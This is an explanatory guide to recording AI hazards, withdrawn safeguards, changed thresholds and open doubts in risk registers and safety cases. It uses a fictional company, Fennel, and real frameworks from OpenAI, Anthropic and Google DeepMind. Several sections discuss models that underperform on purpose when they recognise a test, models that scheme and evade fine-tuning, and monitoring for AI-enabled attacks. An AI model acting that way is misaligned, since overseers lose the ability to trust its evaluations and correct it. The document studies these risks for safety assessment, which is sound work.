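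There are sensible arguments for treating persuasion differently. The 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is a causal pathway to severe harm. Such a pathway is difficult to trace from a persuasive argument to thousands of deaths. OpenAI (2026) also argued, in the governance framework it published on 28 May, that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. Someone running an influence campaign might use hundreds of accounts, each posting messages that look harmless. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the campaign, but staff monitoring the accounts might notice the pattern.

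This is a good argument for choosing monitoring as the safeguard. It isn't evidence that models are bad at persuasion or that the harm would be small, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it is. The removal changed the scope of one document, so a register should not record it as a finding of safety.

Other developers chose different risks to cover. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 left out persuasion because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to mark a hazard "unverified" and set a date to review it. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 included harmful manipulation. A reader who compared only the lists of categories might think the companies had found different dangers in their models.

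By May 2026, the risk was back in one of OpenAI's documents, a governance framework that covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. The reason is most likely legal, since OpenAI designed the framework partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies must always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The risk's return therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI had found its models to be more dangerous.

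OpenAI sets out tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and doesn't yet estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it does for the other risks. Without a threshold for manipulation, it can't give a model the kind of precautionary rating it has given for biology and cybersecurity.

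*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in June 2026, is strong reason to doubt any dismissal that rests on models being poor persuaders. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision, which didn't rest on that claim. It also doesn't settle whether a model could cause harm on the scale OpenAI tracks, or whether monitoring would catch someone who tried to cause it.

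A clear entry would mark the severe-harm claim as "unverified" and the decision as "dismissed: out of scope of the Preparedness Framework from April 2025". It would list monitoring as a safeguard with a separate verification status, and new evidence about persuasion as a reason to reopen the entry. The June study would then have triggered a review. If the entry contained only "out of scope", better evidence about how persuasive models are would never reopen it, because the scope would not have changed.

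### Entry H4

On 22 April, Fennel's head of safety dismisses H4. The decision reads "dismissed: out of scope, because the usage policy bars medical devices". The standing remains "present" and the policy remains "in force, unverified". The dismissal lapses on 22 October, or earlier if Fennel signs a contract or grants a policy exception involving a medical device, or if anyone finds a customer building one.

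The dismissal is fairly weak because a customer can ignore the policy. Fennel could have checked its customer list for medical companies, or openly accepted the risk. But Fennel recorded what the dismissal depends on, so someone can tell when that stops being true.

On 9 June, the commercial director approves a contract, along with an exception to the usage policy, for a maker of bedside hospital monitors that wants Fennel 2.0 to summarise alarms for nurses. Fennel's contract form includes a question about whether the customer makes medical devices, and a "yes" sends a message to the safety team. Without that question, the team would not have known that the reopening condition had been met.

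The commercial director offers to write "risk accepted, customer responsible" in the entry, but he doesn't have the authority to accept this risk. A summary that leaves out an alarm could kill a patient, and nobody has tested how often this happens, so the risk counts as high and only the chief executive may accept it. "Customer responsible" is also wrong here, because it is a ground for dismissing a risk and the monitor maker hasn't agreed to take this one on.

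The entry now reads as follows, with the earlier version kept in its history:

- **Hazard:** a customer builds the model into a medical device.
- **Scope and model version:** Fennel 2.0, all customers, including the bedside monitor project.
- **Standing:** present.
- **Decision:** none yet. The dismissal of 22 April has been void since 9 June.
- **Safeguards:** (1) Usage policy. Owner: legal team. In force for other customers, unverified; does not apply to the monitor maker. (2) Original alarms shown next to each summary. Owner: the monitor maker. Planned, unverified.
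- **Evidence:** contract and policy exception of 9 June. No tests of alarm summaries on file.
- **Author:** D. Marsh, safety team.
- **Approver:** none yet. Chief executive, while the risk counts as high.
- **Date:** 10 June 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** another medical customer; a new version of the model or the monitor's software; any report of a missed alarm; in any case 1 September 2026.

The hospital can't use the monitors with the model until the team has reduced the risk or the chief executive has accepted it. If she accepts it, the record might read: "I accept this risk for a trial on one ward until 30 September 2026. Nurses will still hear every alarm and see the original next to the summary. We considered waiting for a larger test, but the trial is the only way to find out whether nurses stop reading the originals. This acceptance is void if a nurse misses an alarm or the trial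 moves to a second ward." The hospital's safety officer should sign it too.

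## Recording a safeguard that was weakened, switched off or withdrawn

On 15 June, six days after giving up a safeguard for one customer by exempting the monitor maker from its usage policy, Fennel gives up another safeguard for all its customers. To save money, the head of platform operations moves the staff who review high-volume accounts by hand to customer support. Before moving them, he searches the register for "reviewers" and finds entry H3.

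The line about manual review has to stay in the entry because the next reader needs to know how many abusive accounts the reviewers used to catch and that the company could bring the reviewers back.

### Steps for recording the change

1. Record the last state in which the safeguard is known to have worked: what it did, on which routes, with what result, and when someone last checked.
2. Record the date of the change and the reason for it.
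3. Find every entry that relied on the safeguard.
4. Return those entries to open until someone has assessed the residual risk afresh. In Fennel's register, this means setting the decision back to "none yet".
5. Name the person who approved the change and, separately, the person who accepts the risk it leaves.

A search for "manual review" finds only H3, but losing the reviewers affects H4 too. They were the only people at Fennel who regularly looked at what customers were doing, and the most likely to notice a customer breaking the rules by building a medical device. The usage policy in H4 is therefore weaker without them. The safety team learns this by asking the reviewers what else they used to catch, and adds a note to H4. H1 doesn't change, because the test behind it used no safeguards.

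The same steps apply when a safeguard is only weakened. Suppose engineers make the request classifier in H2 less strict because it blocks too many harmless questions. The classifier is still in force, but the test in which it blocked 190 of 200 attacks used the old setting. At the new setting it is unverified until someone repeats the test.

These steps are not a published standard. The closest rule from an AI developer is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy. The company commits to keeping its safeguards as its risk reports describe them, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. Each report must also cover noteworthy temporary lapses since the previous one and what they mean for the overall level of risk. But these reports come out only every three to six months. A register should record a change to a safeguard on the day it happens, because someone may rely on the entry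 the next day.

### Reasons for the change

The reason tells the next reader what to check.

| Reason | What the entry has to show | Effect on residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is gone | The removal or test that settled it | None, within the limits of that evidence |
| A better safeguard replaced it | The replacement's own test results, on every route the old one protected | Lower, once someone has checked the replacement |
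| It did not work | The test it failed | Little change, but earlier estimates were too low |
| It cost too much | The saving, the extra risk and who accepted it | Higher |
| Competitors lack it | What competitors do, and why that matters to the people at risk | Higher, unless the harm would happen anyway through a competitor |
| Someone suspended it for a time | The end date, who will restore it and what protects people meanwhile | Higher until it is running again |

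People will be tempted to record a reason that sounds better than the real one. Fennel's real reason is cost, but the head of platform operations suggests "replaced by automatic detection". Engineers plan to finish automatic detection in September, and until it is running, Fennel has not replaced the safeguard.

If a safeguard didn't work, the team should also correct the older risk estimates that assumed it did. A safeguard that turns out never to have run needs an incident record too.

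"Competitors lack it" is not by itself evidence about the risk from Fennel's own product. It could still be relevant if fraudsters would move to another company's model as soon as Fennel blocked them, because the manual review would then protect fewer victims than the number of cases it catches suggests. The claim that fraudsters would move needs evidence.

Suspensions can easily become permanent. Anthropic's policy asks the company to make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk, but exempts temporary ones. Under this rule, a suspension without an end date could count as temporary for years. Fennel therefore treats a suspension as a withdrawal once its end date has passed.

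### Entry H3

Until June, Fennel had no evidence that the manual review worked. At the scheduled check on 1 June, the safety team discovered that platform operations had done the same kind of review for the previous model and kept its own records. The team compared a year of these records with customer complaints and payment disputes. It counted 40 abusive accounts, of which the reviewers had caught 30. The head of safety rated the risk from the other ten as medium and accepted it.

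| | Abusive accounts a year | Caught by review | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| With manual review | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Without it | 40 | 0 | Up to 40 |

The hazard is the same in both rows, since customers are no more inclined to abuse the model than before, but the residual risk is up to four times as high. If the entry recorded only that abuse had risen, an investigator might spend weeks looking for a change in the customers when the cause was a staffing decision.

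The figure is "up to 40" because a bank or a victim's complaint may still stop some accounts. It also assumes that abuse continues at last year's rate, but more fraudsters might sign up if they learn that nobody is checking.

The safety team now rates the risk as serious, which puts it beyond the head of safety's authority. The chief technology officer accepts it on 24 June, for three months. He should have been asked before the reviewers moved, and the entry shows the nine days in which nobody had accepted the risk:

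- **Hazard:** customers use high-volume accounts to abuse the model, for example to write fraudulent messages in bulk.
- **Scope and model version:** Fennel 2.0, API accounts only.
- **Standing:** present.
- **Decision:** accepted until 30 September 2026. The acceptance of 1 June has been void since 15 June.
- **Safeguards:** (1) Manual review of accounts that send more than 50,000 requests a day. Withdrawn on 15 June 2026 because of cost; change approved by the head of platform operations. Last working state: 30 of 40 abusive accounts caught in a year, partly verified. (2) Automatic detection of bulk abuse. Owner: R. Osei, platform engineering. Planned, unverified.
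- **Evidence:** review records for the previous model, June 2025 to May 2026. Estimated residual risk: up to 40 abusive accounts a year, instead of 10.
- **Author:** D. Marsh, safety team.
- **Approver:** chief technology officer.
- **Date:** 24 June 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** complaints about more than five accounts in a month; a delay to the automatic detection; a new model release; in any case 30 September 2026.

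### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards. As GovAI summarises it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In the May 2025 version, the last before the change, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

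Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. For highly capable models, roughly those that could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, it still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

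- Anthropic has a clear lead, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their safety measures.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but this is not a commitment that readers can hold the company to.

The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

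Anthropic's announcement describes three more difficulties: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. For the last of these, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the highest of its security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguard levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the intent of the policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

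Critics read the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the new policy neither sets a gate that a model must pass before release nor ensures that Anthropic keeps the practical ability to pause. The two situations above also leave out the one thezvi considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards.

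*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the company on the grounds that it could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think the policy was binding.

A company may be entitled to withdraw a promise even if others have reasonably relied on it in their plans. A register can reduce misunderstanding by recording, from the start, who may withdraw a promise and under what conditions.

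### What to record when a promise ends

The last working state of a promise is harder to describe than that of Fennel's manual review, because a promise has no catch rate. The entry can record what the promise required, whether anyone ever had to act on it and what it achieved while it was in force. For example, Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons.

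Those classifiers kept running, and version 3.0 promises to maintain or improve on them. The end of the pledge therefore had little immediate effect on the risk from models already in use. It matters for later models, because "we would stop" is no longer an answer to what happens if safeguards aren't ready in time. An outside reader who kept a register might write:

- **Hazard:** Anthropic trains or releases a model whose risks its safeguards can't yet contain.
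- **Safeguards:** (1) Promise to pause. Withdrawn on 24 February 2026. (2) Promise to delay highly capable models in two competitive situations. In force since that date, unverified.
- **Reason:** a pause by one company might leave less careful ones in front.
- **Change approved by:** under the policy's rules, the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.
- **Residual risk:** little changed for released models; not yet assessed for later ones.
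- **Reopening condition:** a model approaches a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready.

If the same register had listed the pledge and the classifiers together as "scaling policy: in force", the entry would have looked the same on 23 and 25 February.

### When the threshold changes

A new threshold can also change a status, even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. For example, four usable answers in the test for H1 would have meant "not ruled out" at Fennel's threshold of 2%, but "ruled out" at 5%.

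Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, according to the change log in the July version of its policy. The table compares the February and July wording.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
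| What they could do | Create or obtain such weapons, and deploy them | Design and deploy one from start to finish, which would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to thezvi, the new version is narrower because it covers only substitution for experts, not other ways a model could help. That seems right about the kind of help, but the new wording is broader in severity because it also covers less extreme catastrophes. A result under one wording therefore can't simply be converted into a result under the other.

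In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced actors uplift, meaning a real increase in what they can do, towards novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the August report, in which Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who read only "threshold not met" in both reports would miss that change. A register should give both wordings a column:

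| Assessment | Against "significantly help" | Against "functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not met, in Anthropic's judgement | Not assessed; the wording came later |
| August 2026, newer models | Not ruled out | Not met, in Anthropic's judgement |

"Not ruled out" is an inference from The Next Web's account. "Met" would be wrong, because the old threshold also required potential harm far beyond COVID-19, and significant uplift might fall short of that.

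To fill in such a table, the team should:

1. Keep the old wording in full, with the dates between which it applied.
2. Assess the newest model against both wordings in at least one report.
3. Reassess an older model against the new wording if the evidence allows, and otherwise write "not assessed".
4. State whether the change makes the threshold easier or harder to reach, and whether a result was pending when someone proposed it.

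The extra assessment takes time, and a developer may object that it replaced the old wording because it was poor. "Significantly help" is hard to measure, but one overlapping report still lets readers see how much of a change in status came from the model and how much from the rewrite. Thezvi accepts that a developer may loosen its rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a particular result is about to trigger them.

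When a developer changes a target it has missed, a register should continue to show the miss. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in its new policy, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well be better, but the evaluations were late under the rule that applied at the time.

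### Where readers can find such changes

For each of the four risks it covers, Anthropic's February risk report has a subsection on changes to safeguards since the previous report. A fixed heading is useful because the writer has to put something under it, even if it is only "none". But each subsection covers only the period since the previous report, so a reader who wants a safeguard's full history has to read every report.

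The reports can also lag behind events. Since July, each report has had to be complete only up to a coverage date, which may be 30 days before publication. If Anthropic switched off a safeguard the day after that date and published its next report six months after the current one, readers might not learn of the change for about seven months.

Policy change logs are quicker, because Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and logging the differences. The entries vary a lot in quality. In May 2025, Anthropic used a full paragraph to explain an amendment that excluded certain insiders from a security standard. The policy's own log has two sentences on version 3.0, which describe it as a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. The public update page also mentions the new roadmaps and risk reports, but neither log mentions the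 promise to pause. The page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

The May 2026 entry gives only one reason for the new weapons threshold, "to better track the threat model of concern", and omits the old wording and the direction of the change. The July entry on automated research is much better because it includes a borderline case, in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI tools, and gives the reason this case wouldn't meet the revised threshold.

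A good format already exists for small corrections. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the date, the old words, the new words and the section where they appear. Fennel's log adds the reason, the effect on risk and the approver:

> 15 June 2026. H3, manual review: "in force" → "withdrawn". Reason: cost. Residual risk: higher. Change approved by: head of platform operations.

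Old versions should remain available too. Anthropic keeps an archive of the goals in its safety roadmap, and says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. Readers can use the archive to check whether it keeps to this.

California law requires some of this. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a large frontier developer that materially modifies its frontier AI framework must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), "large" means that the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

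SB 53's duty applies to the framework, so a developer could switch off a safeguard without triggering the duty if the framework's text stays accurate. The duty may not cover promises in other documents either. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The company uses such documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its scaling policy. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to justify dropping the pledge, although the company published its reasons the same day.

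Anthropic's rule is stricter on timing than California's law, which lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. But the law requires a justification, while Anthropic's rule requires only a record of the differences. Fennel is too small for the California law to apply, but it adopts both requirements for its register, so the new text and the reason for it must be in place before a change takes effect.

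## Recording open doubts in a safety case

Fennel's register has a separate entry for each hazard, but the chief executive wants one document that justifies releasing Fennel 2.0 to the public. In early May, the safety team starts writing a safety case, using register entries as evidence. Statuses work differently in a safety case than in the register, because a doubt about one part of the argument can also undermine every claim that depends on it.

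### How one open doubt affects the claims above it

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the inferences that lead from evidence to claims or from one claim to another. People can have a specific reason to doubt any of these, which safety engineers call a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types:

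- A **rebutting** defeater challenges a claim directly. For example, an outside team gets usable answers from Fennel 2.0 to 5% of its questions.
- An **undermining** defeater challenges the evidence. For example, the biologists who marked the answers used a faulty answer key.
- An **undercutting** defeater challenges an inference. For example, the model recognised that it was in a test and gave worse answers than it would give a real user.

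The type of doubt suggests what to do next. If the answer key was faulty, the biologists can mark the answers again, but this wouldn't help if the model had held back.

Fennel's safety case covers H1, the biological weapons hazard, in four lines. A team member points out that the model may have recognised the test and records this as defeater D1.

| Line | Content | Status while D1 is open |
|---|---|---|
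| 1. Top claim | Releasing Fennel 2.0 would not make it much easier for a novice to build a biological weapon | Unsupported |
| 2. Claim | Fennel 2.0 gives real users usable answers to no more than 2% of beginners' questions | Unsupported |
| 3. Inference | The model answers real users no better than it answered the testers | Challenged by D1 |
| 4. Evidence | Test of 23 March: no usable answers to 300 questions | Stands |

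D1 doesn't affect line 4, since the model gave no usable answers. But line 2 is about real users, and the test supports it only if line 3 holds. While line 3 is in doubt, line 2 has no support, and neither does line 1, which depends on line 2.

This rule comes from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. As Barrett and colleagues explain it, a claim becomes "unsupported" if an investigation confirms a doubt about it or can't settle the doubt. Every claim above it then becomes unsupported too. A claim becomes "false" only if someone confirms an "exact defeater", which in effect states the opposite of the claim.

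"Unsupported" therefore means only that this argument doesn't yet show that Fennel 2.0 is safe, not that the model is dangerous. H1 can stay "ruled out" in the register for now, because the entry already lists this doubt as a limit of the test. If the team finds that the model does hold back in tests, H1 goes back to "not ruled out".

People often draw safety cases as diagrams, and the common notations have marks for unfinished parts. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a small hollow diamond below a claim means nobody has worked out its support yet, and an oval with the letter A contains an assumption. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard format for safety case software, attaches a label to each claim, such as "needsSupport", "assumed" or "defeated". In the templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), any claim that the writer asserts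 without justification counts as an assumption.

An undeveloped claim, marked with a diamond, is one that nobody has argued for yet, which is close to "unverified" in a register. A challenged claim has an open defeater, which means somebody has made the argument and somebody else has found a specific problem with it. Version 3 of GSN lets authors record challenges in the diagram itself, but Gohar and colleagues warn that diagrams with this much detail quickly become hard to read. Fennel keeps its diagram simple and records each defeater on a separate page.

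### Why small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a hypothetical safety case in which a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must then revise the safety case in time, and the developer must take the model offline within a day of learning that its safety claim no longer holds. For illustration, the researchers gave these steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%.

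If the steps are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the confidence in the seven-day claim is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43%

If they may not be independent, the team can add up the doubts instead:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 30%

This is the lowest the confidence can be, however the steps are related. Both results are well below 60%, the confidence in the weakest step. For an argument with seven components to reach 95% confidence, each component needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to be that sure, especially about future events such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. They suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help.

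These percentages can help a team compare two versions of an argument or decide which part to work on, but they shouldn't replace a status. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figure that their method gives for a top claim. When other researchers interviewed 19 safety practitioners, 13 had negative views of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely defeaters are to hold up. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts who revised their estimates over several rounds. For seven of the eight defeaters in a published cyber safety case template, the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme and bypass fine-tuning (a form of further training), was 19%. The estimates changed little when the researchers repeated the process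 ten times, but this shows only that the method is consistent, since nobody knows the right answers. A developer could use such estimates to choose which defeater to investigate first, but should leave each defeater's status at "open" until someone has investigated it.

### Answered doubts and residual doubts

A team using Assurance 2.0 first builds the argument for safety, then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and finally assesses the remaining doubts. The work is finished when, in Bloomfield and Rushby's words, "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

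The team can answer a defeater by showing that it is wrong, or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. If a minor doubt remains, it can stay in the case as a residual doubt. Someone must then assess how severe and how likely the harm could be, and a person with the authority to accept that risk must accept it. If a significant doubt remains, the case has failed to support its top claim, and a manager can't make the doubt residual by signing for it.

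Deciding which doubts count as minor is difficult. Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold and, according to Barrett and colleagues, no method for assessing the risk. The record should therefore include the team's reasons for considering a doubt minor, so that a reviewer can disagree with them.

To investigate D1, Fennel's specialist writes two versions of 200 hard but harmless biology questions. One version looks like an exam and the other like a request from a customer. The model answers 61% of the exam versions correctly and 63% of the customer versions. If it generally held back in tests, it should have done clearly worse on the exam versions. The comparison could have missed a small difference, though, and the model might hold back only on dangerous subjects, which harmless questions can't reveal. The team records this:

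- **Defeater D1:** the model may recognise a test and give worse answers than it would give real users.
- **Challenges:** line 3, the inference from the test to real users.
- **Status:** residual, accepted until 1 July 2026.
- **Evidence:** comparison of 8 May, 61% correct on exam versions and 63% on customer versions.
- **Remaining doubt:** the model may hold back only on dangerous subjects.
- **Why the team considers it minor:** on 23 March, an outside specialist had up to 12 tries at each question, all worded like ordinary requests, and got no usable answer.
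- **Accepted by:** chief executive, 12 May 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** a new model version; any usable answer to a real user; any evidence that the model treats tests differently.

Lines 1 and 2 have support again, with one residual doubt, which the team also lists on the first page of the safety case. A reviewer who objects that no doubt about biological weapons is minor can at least see what the team relied on, and ask for a better test if she isn't convinced.

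Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three categories, and Barrett and colleagues propose a fourth, contextual doubt.

| Category | What the doubt concerns | Example at Fennel |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the conclusion really follows from the claims below it | Usable answers to 2% of questions may be enough to help some novices |
| Evidential | A small problem that affects several pieces of evidence | The same two biologists marked every test |
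| Interior | A valid step that may not hold where people use the system | The argument assumes a novice working alone, but customers may share answers |
| Contextual | Something outside the developer's control | Another company's tool might make Fennel 2.0's incomplete answers more useful |

Barrett and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Contextual doubts also overlap with interior ones, since both depend on where people use the system. The new contextual category is still useful in a record because it shows that more testing of the model won't remove the doubt. Somebody has to watch for a change outside the model instead, so the entry needs a reopening condition that describes that change.

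Contextual doubts also show a weakness in the method. Developers can't test a model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has invented yet, so the hypothetical cyber case relies on monitoring to catch them. But monitoring may miss an attack because it is new. The method then requires someone to assess that risk, but nobody can say how harmful or likely an unknown attack is. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the wider system's ability to cope with an attack that gets through. Until a developer can make that argument, it would be more accurate to leave such a doubt "open" than to mark it "residual", which implies that someone has assessed the risk.

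### Defeater Cards

Gohar and colleagues turned their 16 criteria for recording doubts into a form called a Defeater Card. It has a short header, with a version number, a date and a status such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual". Below that, the writer explains:

- what the defeater challenges, and how people discovered it;
- why it matters, and what assumptions it depends on;
- who examined it, and what expertise they had;
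- when it arises;
- where in the system it applies;
- how the team monitors or reduces it, and what risk remains.

If someone dismisses a defeater, the card should include the reason so that reviewers can check it later. The form also makes it harder to write a vague defeater. Gohar and colleagues noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which nobody can investigate.

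One of their example cards is about a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight. The claim in the safety case is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air, using a combination of radar, a camera and the radio signals that aircraft broadcast to report their positions. This argument depends on the assumption that combining sensors makes detection more reliable, because one sensor can make up for another's mistakes.

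In simulations and test flights over the Arizona desert, the sensors sometimes disagreed, for example when something partly blocked the view or the radar picked up clutter. The system then switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". This problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions and delayed the drone's response in two of eight test flights. Combining the sensors had made the problem worse, because badly calibrated sensors can make related errors.

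The proposed safeguard keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Results were consistent over 50 repeated flights in changing light. The status is "open" because not every type of drone can use the safeguard, and it addresses only glare. The drone could still miss an aircraft if several sensors fail together.

That seems right, because the safeguard doesn't deal with radar clutter and some drones don't have it. An engineer can also see what to work on next, which a line reading "sensor disagreement: open" would not show. But the card mistakenly labels the challenged claim C3.2, when the article's text calls it G1.2. In a real safety case with hundreds of claims, a mistake like this could lead a reviewer to read the wrong one. Software could prevent this by filling in the reference from the diagram.

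A second card shows that the statuses need clearer definitions. It describes a DNA circuit that has to detect the order in which chemical signals arrive. The card's status is "mitigated", but it lists several remaining risks, such as temperature sensitivity and timing errors that could build up when people connect several circuits. A reader can't tell how "mitigated" differs from "residual" here, or whether anyone has accepted those risks. Under Assurance 2.0, someone would have to assess and accept them before the case could rely on the claim.

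The cards make sense in theory, but there is no evidence yet that they help reviewers find more problems. Gohar and colleagues recommend using them first on projects where one team writes the safety case and another maintains it, because the second team can't rely on memory.

### An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Developers are likely to miss defeaters in their own arguments. Barrett et al. therefore recommend that the team search for them first, then colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally outsiders. Barrett et al. mention a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

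In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both the skill to hide what it is doing and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind tested the model for these abilities and concluded that it didn't have enough of them.

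Six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to this case and published their findings in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months for the group. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

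The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and mark ten of them as ones that DeepMind had already noted. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that:

- the stealth tests might be too specific to predict real sabotage;
- the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests;
- the human results it used for comparison were few and noisy.

DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. But DeepMind neither quantified those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so a reader can't tell whether the defeaters were accepted residual doubts or unsettled questions. A status and a short reason for each defeater would have made this clear.

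Some of the reviewers' own defeaters concern wording. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the wording in the paper's summary is "almost certainly incapable". The diagram also doesn't limit the claim to harm from scheming. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything, so a model that can't scheme might still cause severe harm.

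Other defeaters concern the evidence. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count the 11 as roughly three distinct tests. They consider the results moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use, where it may have tools, memory and more information.

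The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to argue that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's likely bias in the other direction. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. Listing weaknesses without assessing the risk of each is normal and helpful in a research paper. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and being unusually open about its weak points, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

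DeepMind limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, which had passed by the time the review came out. The reviewers also wanted measurable conditions, because developers are trying to make models better at planning and understanding their situation, and those improvements could invalidate the case within the four months.

### Open defeaters in an unfinished case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write software for its robots. Part of the draft reuses DeepMind's argument. They list 18 defeaters, with these statuses:

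| Status | Number of defeaters |
|---|---|
| Open | 6 |
| Open, acknowledged | 6 |
| Acknowledged, unresolved | 2 |
| Addressed, unresolved | 1 |
| Open, for one branch of the argument only | 1 |
| Not resolved, but less important after a change to the case | 1 |
| Superseded | 1 |

None of the 18 doubts is resolved. The superseded one challenged a part of the argument that the researchers have since withdrawn. It isn't clear how "open, acknowledged" differs from "acknowledged, unresolved", or whether anyone is working on the doubts with either label. "Acknowledged" could mean that somebody agrees the doubt is justified, or only that somebody has read it.

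The researchers write that open defeaters show where a safety case needs more evidence or a better argument, so they should not count as evidence that the case will fail. This is reasonable for a draft. A safety case may have no defeaters because nobody has examined it, and a team that expects criticism for every open doubt will soon stop writing them down. The number of open defeaters is also a poor measure of a case's weakness by itself, since one may be fatal and ten others may be easy to fix.

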